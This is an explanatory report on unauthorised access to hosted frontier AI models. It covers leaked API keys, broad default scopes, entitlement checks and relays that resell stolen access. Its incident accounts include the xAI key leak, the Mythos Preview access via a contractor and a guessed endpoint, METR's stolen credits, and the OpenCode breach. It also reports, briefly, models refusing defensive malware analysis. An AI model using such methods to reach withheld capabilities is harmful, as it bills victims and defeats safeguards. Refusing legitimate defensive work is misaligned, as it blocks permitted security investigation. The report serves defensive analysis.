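# Unauthorised Access to Frontier AI Models through Leaked Credentials and Weak Tenant Isolation

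## How access to a hosted AI model is granted, and how it fails

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's machines and answers requests over a network. Most people who use a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) reach it this way, sending and receiving text without receiving a copy of the model. Providers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, serve many customers from the same machines. Each customer is a tenant, with its own users, data, keys and bill. Tenant isolation refers to the measures that stop one tenant from reaching another's data, models, credentials or permissions. A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, a session cookie (the small file that keeps a browser logged in), an API key or a token.

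Access is unauthorised when someone gets answers from a model, or data from the systems around it, without a right to them. Someone else may be billed for the use, another customer's data may leak, or a person may gain a capability that the provider meant to withhold. These harms need different defences. A spending cap limits the bill but does almost nothing to keep someone from gaining a withheld capability, since a few answers may be enough.

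A developer can now sell the same model under two sets of rules and withhold some capabilities from users it has not approved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, at the same price. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Someone without approval can therefore get access to Mythos by using an approved customer's credential, without stealing the model itself.

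### From key to bill

For every request, the provider has to establish who is asking (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). Web services report the two kinds of failure with different error codes. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the convention for OAuth, a standard that lets programs act on a user's behalf. The server returns 401 when a token is invalid, for instance because it has expired, and 403 when the token is valid but the request needs more privileges than the token grants. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists the same two codes, plus 402 for payment problems and 429 for a customer that has hit its rate limit or monthly spending cap.

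Suppose a program at a small firm sends a document to a hosted model to be summarised. With the text it sends an API key, a long secret string that the provider looks up to identify the tenant, the customer it will serve and bill. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes the key as static, meaning that the program sends the same string with every request. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the reply from its service includes the ID of the organisation that owns the key and usually the ID of a workspace, a subdivision that tenants use to keep projects and spending separate.

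If a key has leaked, the lookup still works as designed and matches the thief's request to the victim. A compromised account is worse, because whoever signs in as an employee may be able to create new keys, which keep working until someone notices them. What a key can access depends on the identity it is tied to. On Anthropic's platform, a personal key is tied to one employee, has that person's roles, and stops working when the employee leaves the organisation. A service account key is tied to an identity that belongs to a program. Older workspace keys aren't tied to any such identity and keep working after the employee who created them has left, so a forgotten copy on a former employee's laptop may still work.

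A credential also has a scope, the set of actions and resources it may reach. The firm's summarising program only needs permission to call a model. OpenAI's audit-log documentation gives a scope that narrow, "api.model.request", as an example of what a new key might carry. However, OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists "All" as the default setting for a new key, and the owner has to pick "Restricted" or "Read Only" to reduce it. The creation dialog for service account keys shows no such controls. A thief who finds a key with the default setting can therefore do much more than request summaries. If the firm stores files with the provider, the thief may be able to reach those as well as run up charges.

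Each key has a scope, and each tenant has an entitlement, which is the provider's record of the models and settings that tenant may use. A request for a restricted model, meaning one that is unreleased or offered only to approved users, must pass both the scope check and the entitlement check. If even one route lacks the entitlement check, an ordinary customer can use that route to get the restricted model by requesting it by name.

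*Claude Mythos 5*, a page in the public documentation of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, gives the model's identifier and the address for requests. There are several access routes to guard. Besides its own API, Anthropic lists five cloud offerings on Amazon, Google and Microsoft infrastructure, some operated by Anthropic and others by the cloud company. Users of these offerings authenticate through the cloud provider's identity system, so a stolen cloud credential can also give access to the AI model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they are outside the approval programme for cybersecurity work. This access is deliberate and presumably narrower than direct use of the model,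 but it means that the accounts worth stealing are not limited to those of approved Mythos customers.

A request that has passed these checks goes through the safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and keep the main model from responding. In Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and Anthropic informed the user each time. Fable 5.2 keeps this arrangement, though Help Net Security names Opus 5 as the replacement model for biology. The tenant's entitlement determines which classifiers apply, and some can be lifted while others stay on. For example, Anthropic planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

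If the provider sets those switches wrongly, or if a thief holds a credential from a tenant with the safeguards off, requests are unfiltered from the start and need no special wording. Stolen access differs in this way from a jailbreak, in which an authorised user finds a wording or technique that gets past the safeguards.

The model now runs on hardware that also handles other tenants' requests. Login checks do little to keep those tenants apart. Ward, Davis and colleagues (2024), in the AWS guide *Multi-tenant SaaS authorization and API access control*, point out that a user could pass both authentication and authorisation and still reach another tenant's resources. As AWS's *Tenant isolation* explains, a user's token may include a role that permits reading files. Both checks succeed because the user is genuine and the action is permitted, but neither establishes which tenant owns the file.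 The system also needs to compare the tenant making the request with the tenant that owns the resource, for every user and every access.

One way to isolate tenants is to give each one separate machines and storage, and to block traffic between one tenant's systems and another's. Where tenants share a pool of resources, the access rules have to be finer, sometimes down to single items in a database table. For an AI service, the pool can hold uploaded files, stored conversations and a prefix cache, which is intermediate computation that a model server stores and reuses when two requests begin with the same text.

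A boundary can also fail in the system that issues credentials. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attack on a cloud company's email service. Foreign attackers used a stolen signing key, which the company uses to mark its tokens as genuine. The key should have worked only for tokens in the company's commercial environment, but faulty validation let the attackers sign tokens that also opened enterprise and government mailboxes. They took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency, and better passwords there would not have stopped them. AI providers also accept tokens signed by other systems, so they could make the same mistake.

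Finally, the provider logs the request and bills for it. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes a scheme in which usage counts against the organisation and project named in the request, and each request gets its own ID for later investigation. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar or higher capability, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. A failure at this step lets an intruder who already has access keep it. If no one reads the logs, the first sign of theft may be the invoice, and a tenant whose bills are large and irregular may miss it there too.

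### Why the thief looks like the customer

API keys are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt define as tokens that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. This design is convenient because a developer can paste in a string and the program works. But authentication then identifies only the tenant a request belongs to, not who sent it.

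The provider's systems treat a thief's request as valid. The credential is correct, the request has the victim's scope and entitlements, and the provider charges the victim's account. The request can differ from the victim's own only in its circumstances, such as an unfamiliar network address, an odd hour, a jump in volume or a change of topic. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that in many real cases, token compromise could be detected only by analysing account activity and examining logs. They give no count and are writing about government cloud services in general, but their reasoning applies equally to keys for AI models because it rests on how bearer tokens work.

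Some newer credentials reduce the risk from leaks. With workload identity federation, a program exchanges a signed proof of where it runs for a short-lived token, so there is no long-lived key to leak. The token is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Proof-of-possession schemes address this by tying the token to a private key on the owner's device, which makes a copied token useless by itself.

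A provider cannot be sure who is using a key, so its error messages may reach a thief as well as the legitimate user. If someone uses a key to request a workspace it cannot reach, Anthropic returns the same "not found" error as for a workspace that does not exist, so the holder of a stolen key learns nothing about the tenant's other projects. The error is more detailed when an administrative key exceeds its scopes. According to Anthropic's *Create an Admin API key*, the message lists the scopes the key has and the ones the call needs, which helps a legitimate administrator but also shows a thief part of what the key can do.

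In June 2026 a US export control directive restricted foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over fears that users could get round the security guardrails. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. This may well be partly because an API key identifies an organisation, not the employee behind a request or that employee's citizenship, and many requests come from automated systems with no employee behind them. About two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models were back by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind the directive in over 99% of cases.

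### What a stolen credential opens

Keys that look alike can differ greatly in how much harm their theft causes. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and sometimes works with them before release, has published the clearest way of sorting them. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) divides what it holds into four categories, from least to most sensitive.

| Category | Data | Credentials |
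|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Transcripts and results that METR has made public | None listed |
| 2. Generic model access | Unpublished results and outputs that involve only public models | API keys to public models |
| 3. Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or with hidden reasoning | API keys to hidden reasoning, non-public models or models without production safeguards |
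| 4. Highly sensitive information | Model architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | None listed |

Hidden reasoning is the working that a model writes out before its answer and that the provider does not show to ordinary customers.

A stolen key to a public model gives access that most people could buy, so its most obvious value is free use. Output from Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, roughly a short word), so a thief who generates a billion tokens leaves someone else with a $40,000 bill. Security researchers use the term LLMjacking for running AI models at someone else's expense through stolen credentials or exposed endpoints.

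The thief also acts under the victim's identity. If the requests concern fraud or malware, the provider's logs link them to the victim, and a ban would apply to the victim's account.

Anthropic offers its API only in supported countries and regions. Someone elsewhere can use a key from a customer in one of those places to pass for a permitted user, unless the provider also checks where the traffic comes from. A relay, a server that takes requests from many users and forwards them under accounts that are not theirs, can get round that check too. Even a public model is a withheld capability for a person in a banned region. The danger of a theft therefore depends partly on who the thief is, and the line between METR's categories 2 and 3 does not quite match the line between harmless and dangerous theft.

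Category 3 keys give access to models that are not for general sale, but how much a thief gains depends on the model and the task. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of its sessions never triggered a fallback to the weaker model, and that in those sessions it performed effectively the same as Mythos 5. For nearly all work, then, a stolen Mythos credential is no more useful than an ordinary Fable account. The difference lies in the few sessions that do trigger a fallback. In Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, so a Mythos credential is a large gain for someone who wants those tasks done and for hardly anyone else. A key to an unreleased model, however, may give the thief a general capability that no paying customer has.

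METR calls its taxonomy simplified and says it omits some gradations, such as models whose users must pass an identity check. It keeps a public model in category 2 even with zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep the customer's traffic. It puts a model in category 3 if its safeguards are disabled or the government restricts access to it. A Mythos key would probably belong in category 3 under that rule.

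A key can also move up a category without being changed. Suppose a firm whose existing keys have full permissions gets approval to use a restricted model. Unless the provider limits that approval to particular keys or workspaces, all of those keys may now give access to the restricted model, including one that leaked the year before.

METR addresses this by limiting the higher categories to staff who need them. METR (2026) had described the arrangement in February. An internal proxy checks a token on every request to a model, and researchers can view transcripts only from models they have clearance for. This controls what each researcher can access within a single tenant, whereas the model provider's key check only confirms that the tenant's key is valid. Someone who steals one researcher's credentials can therefore reach only what that researcher could.

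### Stolen use and stolen weights

Unauthorised use of a hosted model is different from theft of its weights, the numbers (typically billions of them) that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the software to run them has a copy of the model. Hosted access never includes the weights, so a thief with a key must go through the provider for each answer, subject to the same checks and using the same machines. Revocation, which makes a credential stop working before it expires, therefore ends the theft.

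According to OpenAI, a revoked API key stops working within a few seconds, while most other changes to what a key can do take effect within 15 minutes but sometimes take longer. Signed tokens are harder to revoke. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible, because a server that checks only a token's signature and expiry time does not consult a central list. They recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, which limits how long a stolen token can be used. Revoking one key achieves little if the thief controls the account and can create another.

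A provider cannot revoke access to stolen weights. The thief can run the model on private hardware, without the provider's logins, classifiers or logs, and can train it further to remove its refusals. Stealing weights is also much harder than gaining unauthorised access to a hosted model, because the thief must enter the provider's internal systems, copy out a very large file undetected, and have enough computing power to run the model. None of the failures along the request path directly gives a thief any of these.

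Revoking a thief's access does not recover the answers already collected. A single answer may be a working exploit, and a few million may serve as training data for another model. Help Net Security describes illicit distillation as training another model on Claude's outputs, and Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to do this. A distilled model is not a copy of the weights, but whoever trained it can run it without the original provider's permission or safeguards, and its capabilities may come close to those of frontier models. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of such an attempt, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

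## Reported incidents: restricted models and stolen keys

Enough detail is public about four cases from 2025 and 2026 to trace a credential from its exposure to the clean-up. At xAI and Anthropic, the access extended to unreleased models. At METR and the coding tool OpenCode, the keys were mostly for public models, and thieves used them at other people's expense.

### xAI: a key in public code

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, develops the Grok models. One of its technical staff leaked an API key on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, as KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported. The repository was public, so anyone who came across it could copy the key and send requests to xAI as that employee. Leaks like this are usually accidents. A programmer keeps the key in a settings file next to the code, then uploads the whole folder without checking.

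GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, found that the key could reach at least 60 private or fine-tuned models, as well as the Grok models open to any customer. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data.) The 60 included an unreleased version of Grok, a development version, and internal models with names such as "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian said that xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of them on data from SpaceX and some on data from Tesla, two of Musk's other companies. It is hard to see why one employee needed a key to all these models, and the leak would have been much less serious if the key had reached fewer of them.

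GitGuardian's system sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. By then Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, had posted about the leak on LinkedIn. GitGuardian's researchers saw his post and wrote directly to xAI's security team, which told them to file a report through HackerOne, the platform that runs xAI's bug bounty programme. A few hours later the repository had been removed from GitHub.

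For almost two months, the only person warned was the employee who had leaked the key, and that person may never have read the warning. There is no sign that xAI's own monitoring detected anything. Deleting the repository did not revoke the key, so anyone who had already copied it could keep using it until xAI cancelled it. KrebsOnSecurity gives no date for the cancellation. Neither xAI nor the employee responded to its requests for comment.

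KrebsOnSecurity reports no misuse of the key, so the harm is hypothetical. Caturegli saw no indication that the key gave access to government or user data. He was more concerned that models trained on a company's internal material may reveal details of it. Even a key that only permits queries can therefore expose data. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's chief marketing officer, went further and suggested that an attacker could alter a model or plant code in the software supply chain. That seems less likely with this key alone, because altering a model takes more permissions than querying it, and GitGuardian described the key only as able to query models.

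### Claude Mythos Preview: a contractor's access and a guessed address

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Mythos 5, on 7 April 2026, but did not put it on general sale. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to a small group of companies so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* lists Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that Mozilla used the model to find and patch more than 270 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which suggests how useful it could be to an attacker.

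Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of outsiders in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents it had viewed and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that there were also screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence because it is much harder to fake than a screenshot, and it means that the access still worked at the time.

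The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* summarises Bloomberg's account of how the users gained access. They belonged to a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group used the contractor's credentials and information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI start-up. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that the group found the model by making what Bloomberg called an "educated guess" about its web address, based on the pattern of Anthropic's addresses for other models. Hackread adds that the channel was devoted to gathering intelligence on unreleased AI models.

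Anthropic has confirmed much less than this. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* quoted a company spokesperson as saying that Anthropic was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". A vendor environment here means the systems in which an outside firm works on Anthropic's models. CBS News reported that Anthropic had detected no breach beyond the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic did not confirm the date, the number of users, the guessed address or the Mercor connection.

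Several claims rest on the group's word, including that it never used Mythos for cybersecurity and only gave it harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Another is that it could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, which The Decoder attributes to Bloomberg's source. The group has an obvious reason to play down what it did with the access, and perhaps to exaggerate how far the access went. Anthropic could check both claims against its logs, if they covered the vendor's environment, but it has not published any result.

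The press accounts also disagree on how the group got access. In most versions, a Discord group included a contractor. Tom's Hardware instead describes a worker at a contracting firm who broke into the protected environment and then opened the model to colleagues. Fortune (2026) wrote that the contractor's membership explained the group's access only "in part". Hackread's account also involves vendors of penetration-testing services, which companies hire to try to break into their systems. The accounts also differ on the reason for the harmless tasks. The Decoder calls them tests, while Tom's Hardware believes the group was trying to avoid notice. All of these outlets were working from Bloomberg's article, so their agreement on the main points is not independent confirmation, and some of the differences may just reflect loose paraphrasing.

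A model's address is not a credential. Amazon publishes the address for Mythos 5, which does no harm as long as the provider checks entitlements. If guessing the address of Mythos Preview was enough to gain access in April, either the contractor's environment already had an entitlement to the model or nothing on that route checked for one. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* makes a related criticism, that Anthropic relied on vendor environments where it should have had technical controls. If the claim about other unreleased models is true, the vendor's environment could routinely reach unreleased models, and the fault was not a one-off mistake with a new model.

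Security practitioners were harsher about detection. In *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), published by IANS, a firm that advises corporate security teams, Jake Williams assumed that Anthropic had not detected the access itself. He wrote that if Mythos were as dangerous as the company's marketing implied, a lack of first-class anomaly detection would be "wildly irresponsible". His assumption is probably right, since Anthropic's public statement refers to a report rather than a detection by its own systems. Ordinary coding requests from a contractor's account would look like normal work, which would partly excuse missing the access. But Mythos Preview had few approved users, so a new user should be easier to spot there than on a public model.

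Williams also concluded that Anthropic was holding Mythos back for lack of computing capacity, not because of the danger. That doesn't follow, because a company can believe something is dangerous and still guard it badly.

*Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group* (Harris, 2026) still described the inquiry as open on 27 May, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco) says the vendor's name was not public. It is therefore unclear when the access ended, and whether Anthropic ended it by revoking one credential or by changing what vendors can reach.

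### Behind the guess: Mercor and LiteLLM

Mercor recruits people to give feedback on the output of AI models, so it holds data from the companies that develop them. Tom's Hardware traces the Mythos access back through Mercor to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. A gateway is software that routes an organisation's requests to several model providers and stores the keys to them. It is an attractive target because whoever controls it may get every key at once.

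According to Forbes, the first major target of a group called TeamPCP was Trivy, a free security scanner that as many as 10,000 companies use to check their software for weaknesses before release. TeamPCP used an AI agent to trick the scanner into exposing a key, and told Forbes that AI had sped up its attacks. The group later compromised LiteLLM. A different group, Lapsus$, used that compromise to get into Mercor, which it had singled out. Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including personal information about the people Mercor recruits. Mercor now faces several class actions, and Meta has paused its contracts with the company.

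The stolen data also revealed how Anthropic names and arranges its models, which helped the Discord group guess where Mythos was. Tom's Hardware fairly attributes Mercor's breach to LiteLLM's, but it goes too far in attributing Anthropic's breach to Mercor's. By every account the group also needed the contractor's access, and no report says that this access came from Mercor. Even without the leak, the group might have worked out where to look from the addresses of Anthropic's earlier models.

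Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, also reports that the LiteLLM breach allegedly happened because of fake security credentials from a supplier called Delve. "Credentials" here seems to mean certificates of good security practice, not passwords or keys. A fake certificate can hide bad practice from customers, but it doesn't give an attacker access.

Even without its weakest links, the chain shows that seemingly harmless information held by a supplier's supplier, such as a naming scheme, can become useful to an intruder months later. Trend Micro places LiteLLM in a wave of such compromises and analyses another from the same month. On 19 April 2026 the hosting company Vercel confirmed an intrusion that had begun at an outside company, Context.ai, and spread to Vercel through OAuth. Vercel encrypted only the stored settings that customers had marked as sensitive, so an intruder with internal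 access could read the rest. Developers often keep API keys in these settings, and a customer who hadn't marked a key as sensitive would have had no reason to think it was exposed.

### METR: three weeks on someone else's credits

The theft at METR in March 2026 began on a server outside METR's own systems, which a researcher had personally rented from Amazon and was using to run AI agents, models that carry out longer tasks with software tools. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which covers only public models and so falls in category 2 of the METR classification. The researcher had deliberately put the control page for the agents on the internet, behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI had written most of it from the researcher's descriptions. It also failed open, so when something went wrong with the login check, the app silently let everyone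 in for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the page by searching public lists of newly registered websites for words related to language models or agents. The rest of the attack took little skill. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it, then left a login credential on the server to get back in later. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used model credits worth about $600,000.

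METR gives three reasons why it did not notice this. First, its evaluations use enormous numbers of tokens, and its work with unreleased models produces a steady stream of odd errors, including false rate-limit warnings, so staff had learned to ignore such errors. Second, its internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding a limit, which would have been a clue. Third, the model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no invoice to alert anyone and no natural ceiling on spending, and METR had no way at the time to set a limit on a key of this kind.

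The last of these reasons probably matters most beyond METR. AI developers also give free credits to other researchers and to start-ups, who are often the least able to monitor their usage. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the $600,000 is the credits' commercial value, not a direct financial loss. Any real cost fell on the developer, whose machines processed the requests. METR did not name the developer.

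METR eventually realised that no evaluation explained the jump in usage and traced it to the researcher's server. It cut off all the researcher's access, copied the server's contents for analysis, replaced every credential it found there and wiped the researcher's laptop. It also told the developer, which suggests that the developer had not raised the alarm itself. METR and an outside security firm, Calif, each looked for further damage and found nothing beyond the one key. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it doesn't own, and now requires a security review before researchers put an app on the public internet. It has also added spending alerts where the provider allows them and tried to get rid of false alarms.

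The attacker reached only public models because METR had deliberately given this researcher no access to anything more sensitive, and METR deserves some credit for that. If a colleague with a category 3 key had made the same mistake, the attacker would have had three weeks with an unreleased model, or with one whose safeguards were off, and the usage would have looked just as normal.

In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to be after money, and METR thinks they may have wanted access to frontier models. METR then watched them search its public systems one by one, largely using AI agents. They tried passwords stolen from other sites, tried to obtain OAuth tokens, scanned new services as soon as they went online, and sent deceptive messages to staff. These attackers had chosen METR, whereas the March thief seems to have been searching for any exposed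 key. An outside tester is a sensible target for someone who wants an unreleased model, because it has some of the developer's access and a much smaller security team.

As far as METR can tell, the attackers got nothing. But during the same weeks, METR's public page for reading test transcripts had a bug. The page also accepted database queries, which could be used to reach unpublished results because of the bug. Those results should have come only from models that were already public, but someone had accidentally loaded some category 3 data into the database. An independent researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the query service offline and paid a reward.

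The logs show that the attackers had incidental contact with this service, but there is no sign that they found the bug. METR considers it highly unlikely that they could have found it, picked out the sensitive transcripts and downloaded them without causing a single error. This argument is reasonable but depends on the logs being complete, and METR has since widened its logging of database queries. After the tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services, including this one. A few days later it switched the service back on with the bug still in it, and it was also lucky that the attackers didn't return.

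METR now keeps its public pages in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one cannot expose the other. It has also hired a security lead, shut down systems it no longer needed and made its credentials expire sooner. By the usual standards, the organisation had been reasonably careful. It had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which is based on an audit of how a company has designed its security controls at one point in time. Such an audit cannot catch an app that a researcher puts on a personal server months later.

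### OpenCode: one store of keys, several providers

OpenCode is an open-source agent for software developers, made by a company called Anomaly. Its chief executive claims about 13 million monthly users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). Teams can also sign up for OpenCode Console, a web service that stores the team's API keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and attaches them to each member's requests. Members never see the keys, so the keys can't leak from their laptops, but the service keeps the keys of many separate customers in one place.

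On 16 October 2026, attackers entered what OpenCode described as a legacy system it was shutting down. The company emailed affected users the next day, warning that keys saved in their workspaces might be exposed. Users who kept their keys only in the OpenCode app on their own machines were safe. The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers, but gave no absolute number. That number can't be calculated from the 13 million total, which covers everyone who uses OpenCode, because Console is a separate service.

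The keys worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the reports do not mention the thieves using them to reach any restricted model. The providers billed the keys' owners for the thieves' use. Some owners got spending alerts, and others found charges they could not explain. Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées et des utilisateurs facturés* relays three of their reports: about $450 across OpenAI and Anthropic, more than $700 at OpenAI, and $1,700. Seemant Sehgal, whose company BreachLock sells security testing, told Global Security Mag (2026) that some users had seen four-figure charges before OpenCode disclosed the breach. If so, those users saw signs of the theft before OpenCode told them, even though it disclosed the breach quickly compared with the other cases.

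The providers did more here than in the xAI or METR cases. According to UA.News' *OpenCode Console incident affected 1.4% of users*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they thought were compromised, and OpenAI returned the credits the attackers had used. OpenCode said it was reimbursing users too. The providers could respond this way because OpenCode had contacted all three and could identify whose keys were at risk, whereas a provider that sees only a burst of strange requests on one account has to guess whether the key was stolen.

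Users still had to replace their keys. As Clubic points out, deleting a key from Console does not disable it at the provider, so a stolen copy keeps working. The software security firm Safeguard, whose advice Infosecurity Magazine reproduces, told users to list every key they had ever stored in Console, including those other administrators had added. It advised them to create replacements, revoke the old keys, and then test that the provider rejects them. Safeguard also warned against assuming a key is safe because it has shown no unusual usage yet. A thief with many keys may not use them all at once.

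OpenCode called the incident part of "a large-scale distillation attack". If someone was training another model on the answers, the incident was much more serious than a few thousand dollars of fraud. Distillation needs bulk requests, and these would be harder for a provider to detect if they were spread over hundreds of real customers' keys. A developer in a country that the provider doesn't serve would also still get its training data.

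But OpenCode hasn't explained how it knows. Some experts TechCrunch consulted doubted the description and noted that no one had shown that the thieves used the keys for distillation. The charges on users' accounts are equally consistent with distillation, resale or plain free use. The text of the requests could settle the question. The providers have it for any traffic they retained, but OpenCode would have it only for requests that went through its own servers. Until one of them publishes evidence, the description is best treated as OpenCode's suspicion. It also makes the company look better, because it presents a break-in to an old server as part of a larger contest between AI developers.

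OpenCode has not disclosed how the attackers got in or how long they were there. Dax Raad, one of Anomaly's founders, said they kept trying to get into the company's systems for 48 hours and that his team used AI agents to help fight them off. The models began to refuse when asked to analyse malicious code, because it set off their security filters. OpenCode later got into Daybreak Blue, an OpenAI programme that gives verified users models less likely to refuse defensive work, and Raad said this helped the investigation.

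### How the cases came to light

Each case is known because something happened that need not have.

| Case | How it became public | Evidence that outsiders used the access | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | A consultant posted about it on LinkedIn | None beyond researchers' checks | When the key stopped working |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An anonymous source went to Bloomberg | Screenshots and a live demonstration | The vendor, the number of users, the result of the inquiry |
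| METR, March 2026 | METR's own account, five months later | About $600,000 of usage | Who took the key, what they used it for, which developer was involved |
| METR, May 2026 | The same account | Probing only | Who the attackers were |
| OpenCode, October 2026 | An email to users, and users' posts about charges | Charges on users' accounts | The way in, the number of keys, the purpose |

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a route works against a real organisation. The incidents show, for instance, that an unreleased model is not safe merely because outsiders don't know its address. But five incidents at four organisations don't show how often such incidents happen. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many organisations hold such keys and how many of them lost one without disclosing it, and no one knows either number.

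Public cases are also a biased sample. Theft of paid use tends to be discovered because someone eventually receives a bill, but theft of access to a restricted model may not be. A few careful questions sent to such a model from a contractor's account cost almost nothing and look like ordinary work. The Mythos group might still be building websites with the model if one person had not talked to a reporter. Public cases therefore probably overstate the share of thefts that are about money and understate the share that are about restricted models, though nobody knows by how much.

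Victims have their own reasons to stay silent. xAI did not comment, and Anthropic said little while its inquiry was under way. METR published far more than either, but it first showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes at their request. This may be innocent, since METR depends on those companies for access and they have secrets to protect, but it means that companies with a stake in even the fullest of these accounts read it before publication.

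Many victims are never named. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) mentions a software architect who opened his bill in April to find $25,000 of usage he had not authorised, and an unnamed organisation whose bill reached nearly $1 million, more than METR lost, before anyone contained the fraud. Outsiders cannot check either figure, and Okta sells login and identity systems, so it benefits when readers worry about stolen accounts.

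## Investigations of the trade in stolen model access

Some thieves use a stolen key themselves, but many sell the access. Investigators describe much the same supply chain. Someone collects credentials in bulk, and someone tests which ones can reach an AI model. The working credentials go into a relay, which spreads its customers' requests across them. Customers pay the relay's operator for a login or key that works only on the relay, and they never see the compromised accounts.

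The relay makes selling stolen access a business. Only the operator sees the stolen keys, so customers can't copy them and leave. When an owner revokes a key, the relay switches to another, and customers may notice at most a short outage.

### Sysdig names the practice

The cloud security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in 2024, modelling it on cryptojacking, in which intruders mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described an intrusion that began at a server with an unpatched flaw in Laravel, a framework for building websites. The intruders took cloud credentials from the server and used them to look for Claude models in the victim's Amazon account.

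Their script could test credentials against ten AI services by sending deliberately invalid requests. The type of error returned showed whether the credentials could reach a model, and the requests cost nothing and caused no jump in usage. A run of malformed requests is therefore an early warning of theft, and Brucato published a detection rule for it. The intruders also checked whether the owner was recording prompts.

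The evidence of resale was weaker. Some requests carried a label that matched open-source relay software, and Brucato inferred that the intruders meant to sell access. The label shows that someone was using a relay but doesn't establish that anyone was paying for it. Brucato also suggested that the intruders might have been trying to extract a model's training data.

He calculated the possible loss, more than $46,000 a day, from the Claude 2 quota of 500,000 tokens a minute and an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, assuming that a thief uses the whole quota around the clock in four regions: 500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080. Nobody had lost that much when he wrote, though losses in later cases were well above it.

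Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) gave a first look at how people used the stolen access. Sysdig had detected more than 85,000 requests by attackers to Amazon's AI service over several months. About 95% of the content was role-play, in which the user chats with the model as if it were a character, and most of the role-play was sexual. One user wanted help with a puzzle, and another, whom Sysdig traced to a Russian university, was building a chatbot as a final-year project to let students look up their timetables and grades. Amazon had restricted its services in Russia, so the student probably couldn't have bought the same access legally.

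This is still the best published sample of what users of stolen access ask for, but it is skewed. Sysdig could read prompts only from people who hadn't checked whether the account was recording them, so careful users are missing. Also, 61,000 of the 85,000 requests arrived within three hours on one day in July, so a few heavy users or scripts may account for much of the total.

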